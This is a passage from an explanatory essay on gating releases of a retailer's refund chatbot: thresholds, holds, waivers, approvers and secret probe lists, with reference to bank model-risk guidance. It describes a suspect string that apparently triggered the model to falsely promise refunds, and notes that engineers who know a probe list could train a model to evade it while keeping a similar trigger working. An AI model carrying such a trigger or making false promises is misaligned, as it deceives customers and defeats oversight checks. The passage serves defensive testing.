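| 200 refund prompts | 0.0 points (−3.7 to +3.7); margin 4 points; pass |
| Suspect strings | Two flags in 50 requests for one string, none without it; limit zero; unresolved |
| Exceptions | None |
| Decision | Hold for up to five working days; name of the approver; reasons |
| Rollback version | March version, restored in a trial on 2 April |

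The approver, who manages fraud prevention, reads the two flagged replies. In both, the model told the customer that a refund was on its way but did not issue one. The retailer's hard limit forbids unauthorised refunds and doesn't mention false promises of them. The approver could reasonably decide that the limit covers such promises or that it doesn't, but she would be deciding after seeing the result and with a release waiting.

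The counts are also inconclusive, because two flags placed at random among the 100 requests would both fall on the same side about half the time. So she holds back the candidate and keeps the March version in service.

She also writes down what will end the hold. The team will run 149 new refund requests with and without the string on both the candidate and the baseline, producing 596 outputs. If the string causes false promises 4% of the time, the candidate is almost certain to make at least one more. The team will reject the candidate if it issues any unauthorised refund, or if the false promises recur only with the string. If both versions make such promises at similar rates, with and without the string, the fault is not new, and the approver can consider promotion while the engineers repair it. For May, the team adds false promises to the written limits before testing begins.

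The hashes in the record show which files the team tested, but not when somebody chose the thresholds. To record that, the team can store the signed threshold file in a log that timestamps entries automatically and that the engineers cannot edit. The 2011 bank guidance similarly recommends that only approved people be able to alter code and that every change be recorded. Its model inventory also lists restrictions on use, exceptions to policy and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. The retailer could add an expiry date to each approval, so that a version doesn't stay in service only because nobody has replaced it.

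A record of the release is of limited use without a record of what the model does afterwards. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the November framework includes records detailed enough to reconstruct significant AI actions, and procedures to suspend a system or reverse the harm. If the chatbot issues unwarranted refunds in May, the retailer will need to know which version issued each one.

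### Automatic blocks and human review

An automatic block applies the same rule to every candidate, and nobody can argue for an exception before a deadline. However, it depends on the grader and the threshold being right. In the April example, a program that applied the zero limit to every flag would have rejected a candidate that had issued no unauthorised refund, while a program that counted only refund calls would have missed a possible trigger.

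It is reasonable to let the software block a candidate but not promote one. A person approves only candidates that the software has passed, and lifting a block requires a second person and a written reason. The retailer releases twelve versions a year, so this adds little work. A company that updates a film-recommendation model several times a day could hardly do the same, and it may be right to promote updates automatically if it can reverse a bad one within minutes.

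Anyone who lifts a block should leave a record that someone later reviews. The 2011 bank guidance recommends that banks track cases in which staff override a model's output, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs repair. The same reasoning applies to a release gate. If approvers lift nine blocks in ten and the released versions cause no trouble, the thresholds are probably too strict, but if those versions do cause trouble, the approvers are too lenient. With only a handful of overrides a year, the retailer can review each one.

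### Secret probe lists

Engineers who know the probe list can train a model to ignore those strings and leave a similar trigger working. This can also happen by accident if somebody pastes the list into a document that later becomes training data. A secret list avoids the problem, but outsiders can't easily check it. A company could claim to run 1,000 probes when most are trivial variations on one string.

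The TrojAI programme had a workable answer. NIST kept the test models on its own servers and ran the competitors' detectors there. The retailer could give its list to an outside reviewer, who would report on the list's coverage without publishing the strings. It could also publish a hash of the list combined with a long random number, so that outsiders cannot guess strings and check them against the hash. When the retailer retires the list and publishes it with the number, anyone can confirm that the list wasn't altered after the test. As with the test prompts, the team should replace any string it has shown to the engineers.

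### Independent approvers and speed

A company with five engineers cannot set up a validation department, and the bank guidance allows for this. The 2011 text lets developers do some of the validation themselves if an independent person reviews it critically. Its test of independence is what people do, and one sign is a history of models that changed because a validator objected. The 2026 text likewise gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the organisation chart.

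For the retailer, separating a few powers may be enough. The engineers train and submit the candidate, but they cannot edit the thresholds or the registry status. Somebody outside the training team maintains the prompts and the probe list. The fraud manager approves or refuses the release, and her bonus does not depend on the release date. An analyst who did not work on the model can give her the help she needs with the statistics. If one engineer has administrator rights over the whole system, that engineer can bypass these divisions.

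Independent review takes time, but the delay often does less harm than it seems. The best estimate is that the second April candidate improves 0.2% of answers, or about 100 of the retailer's 50,000 monthly conversations, so holding it for a week means roughly 23 fewer improved answers. One exploitable refund string could easily do the team more harm than that.

Delaying a release does harm if the version in service has a serious fault, such as revealing customers' addresses. The 2026 bank guidance allows banks to use a model before validation is complete when there is an urgent business need. The retailer could usually return to an older version or switch off the faulty function while it tests the repair, which would be safer.

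### Waivers and gradual loosening

A waiver lets a version go into service despite missing a requirement. This can be sensible, for example when the new version fixes a leak of private data but scores 6 points lower on refund questions. The 2011 bank guidance permits temporary exceptions to validation if the bank sets controls, such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use. The 2026 guidance suggests limits and closer monitoring for a model used before validation, but no deadline. Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy that advises banks on the new text, still recommends a plan with a deadline for fixing the problem.

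Even a waiver with a deadline can become permanent by accident. Suppose the retailer promotes the candidate with the 6-point loss on refunds under a 30-day waiver, and that version becomes the approved baseline. If the next month's candidate has the same fault, it shows no loss against the new baseline and passes the gate, even though the waiver has expired. The retailer should therefore keep comparing each candidate's refund results with those of the last version that passed without a waiver until the engineers have recovered the loss.

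The expiry date also has to trigger a change, because a date in a document won't take the model out of service on its own. The retailer could have the software switch off the chatbot's refund tool when the waiver ends and send refund requests to staff, which would give the people who want the tool back a reason to finish the repair. A renewal should need a more senior approver than the original waiver, and the retailer should never waive the limits on unauthorised refunds or on revealing customers' addresses.
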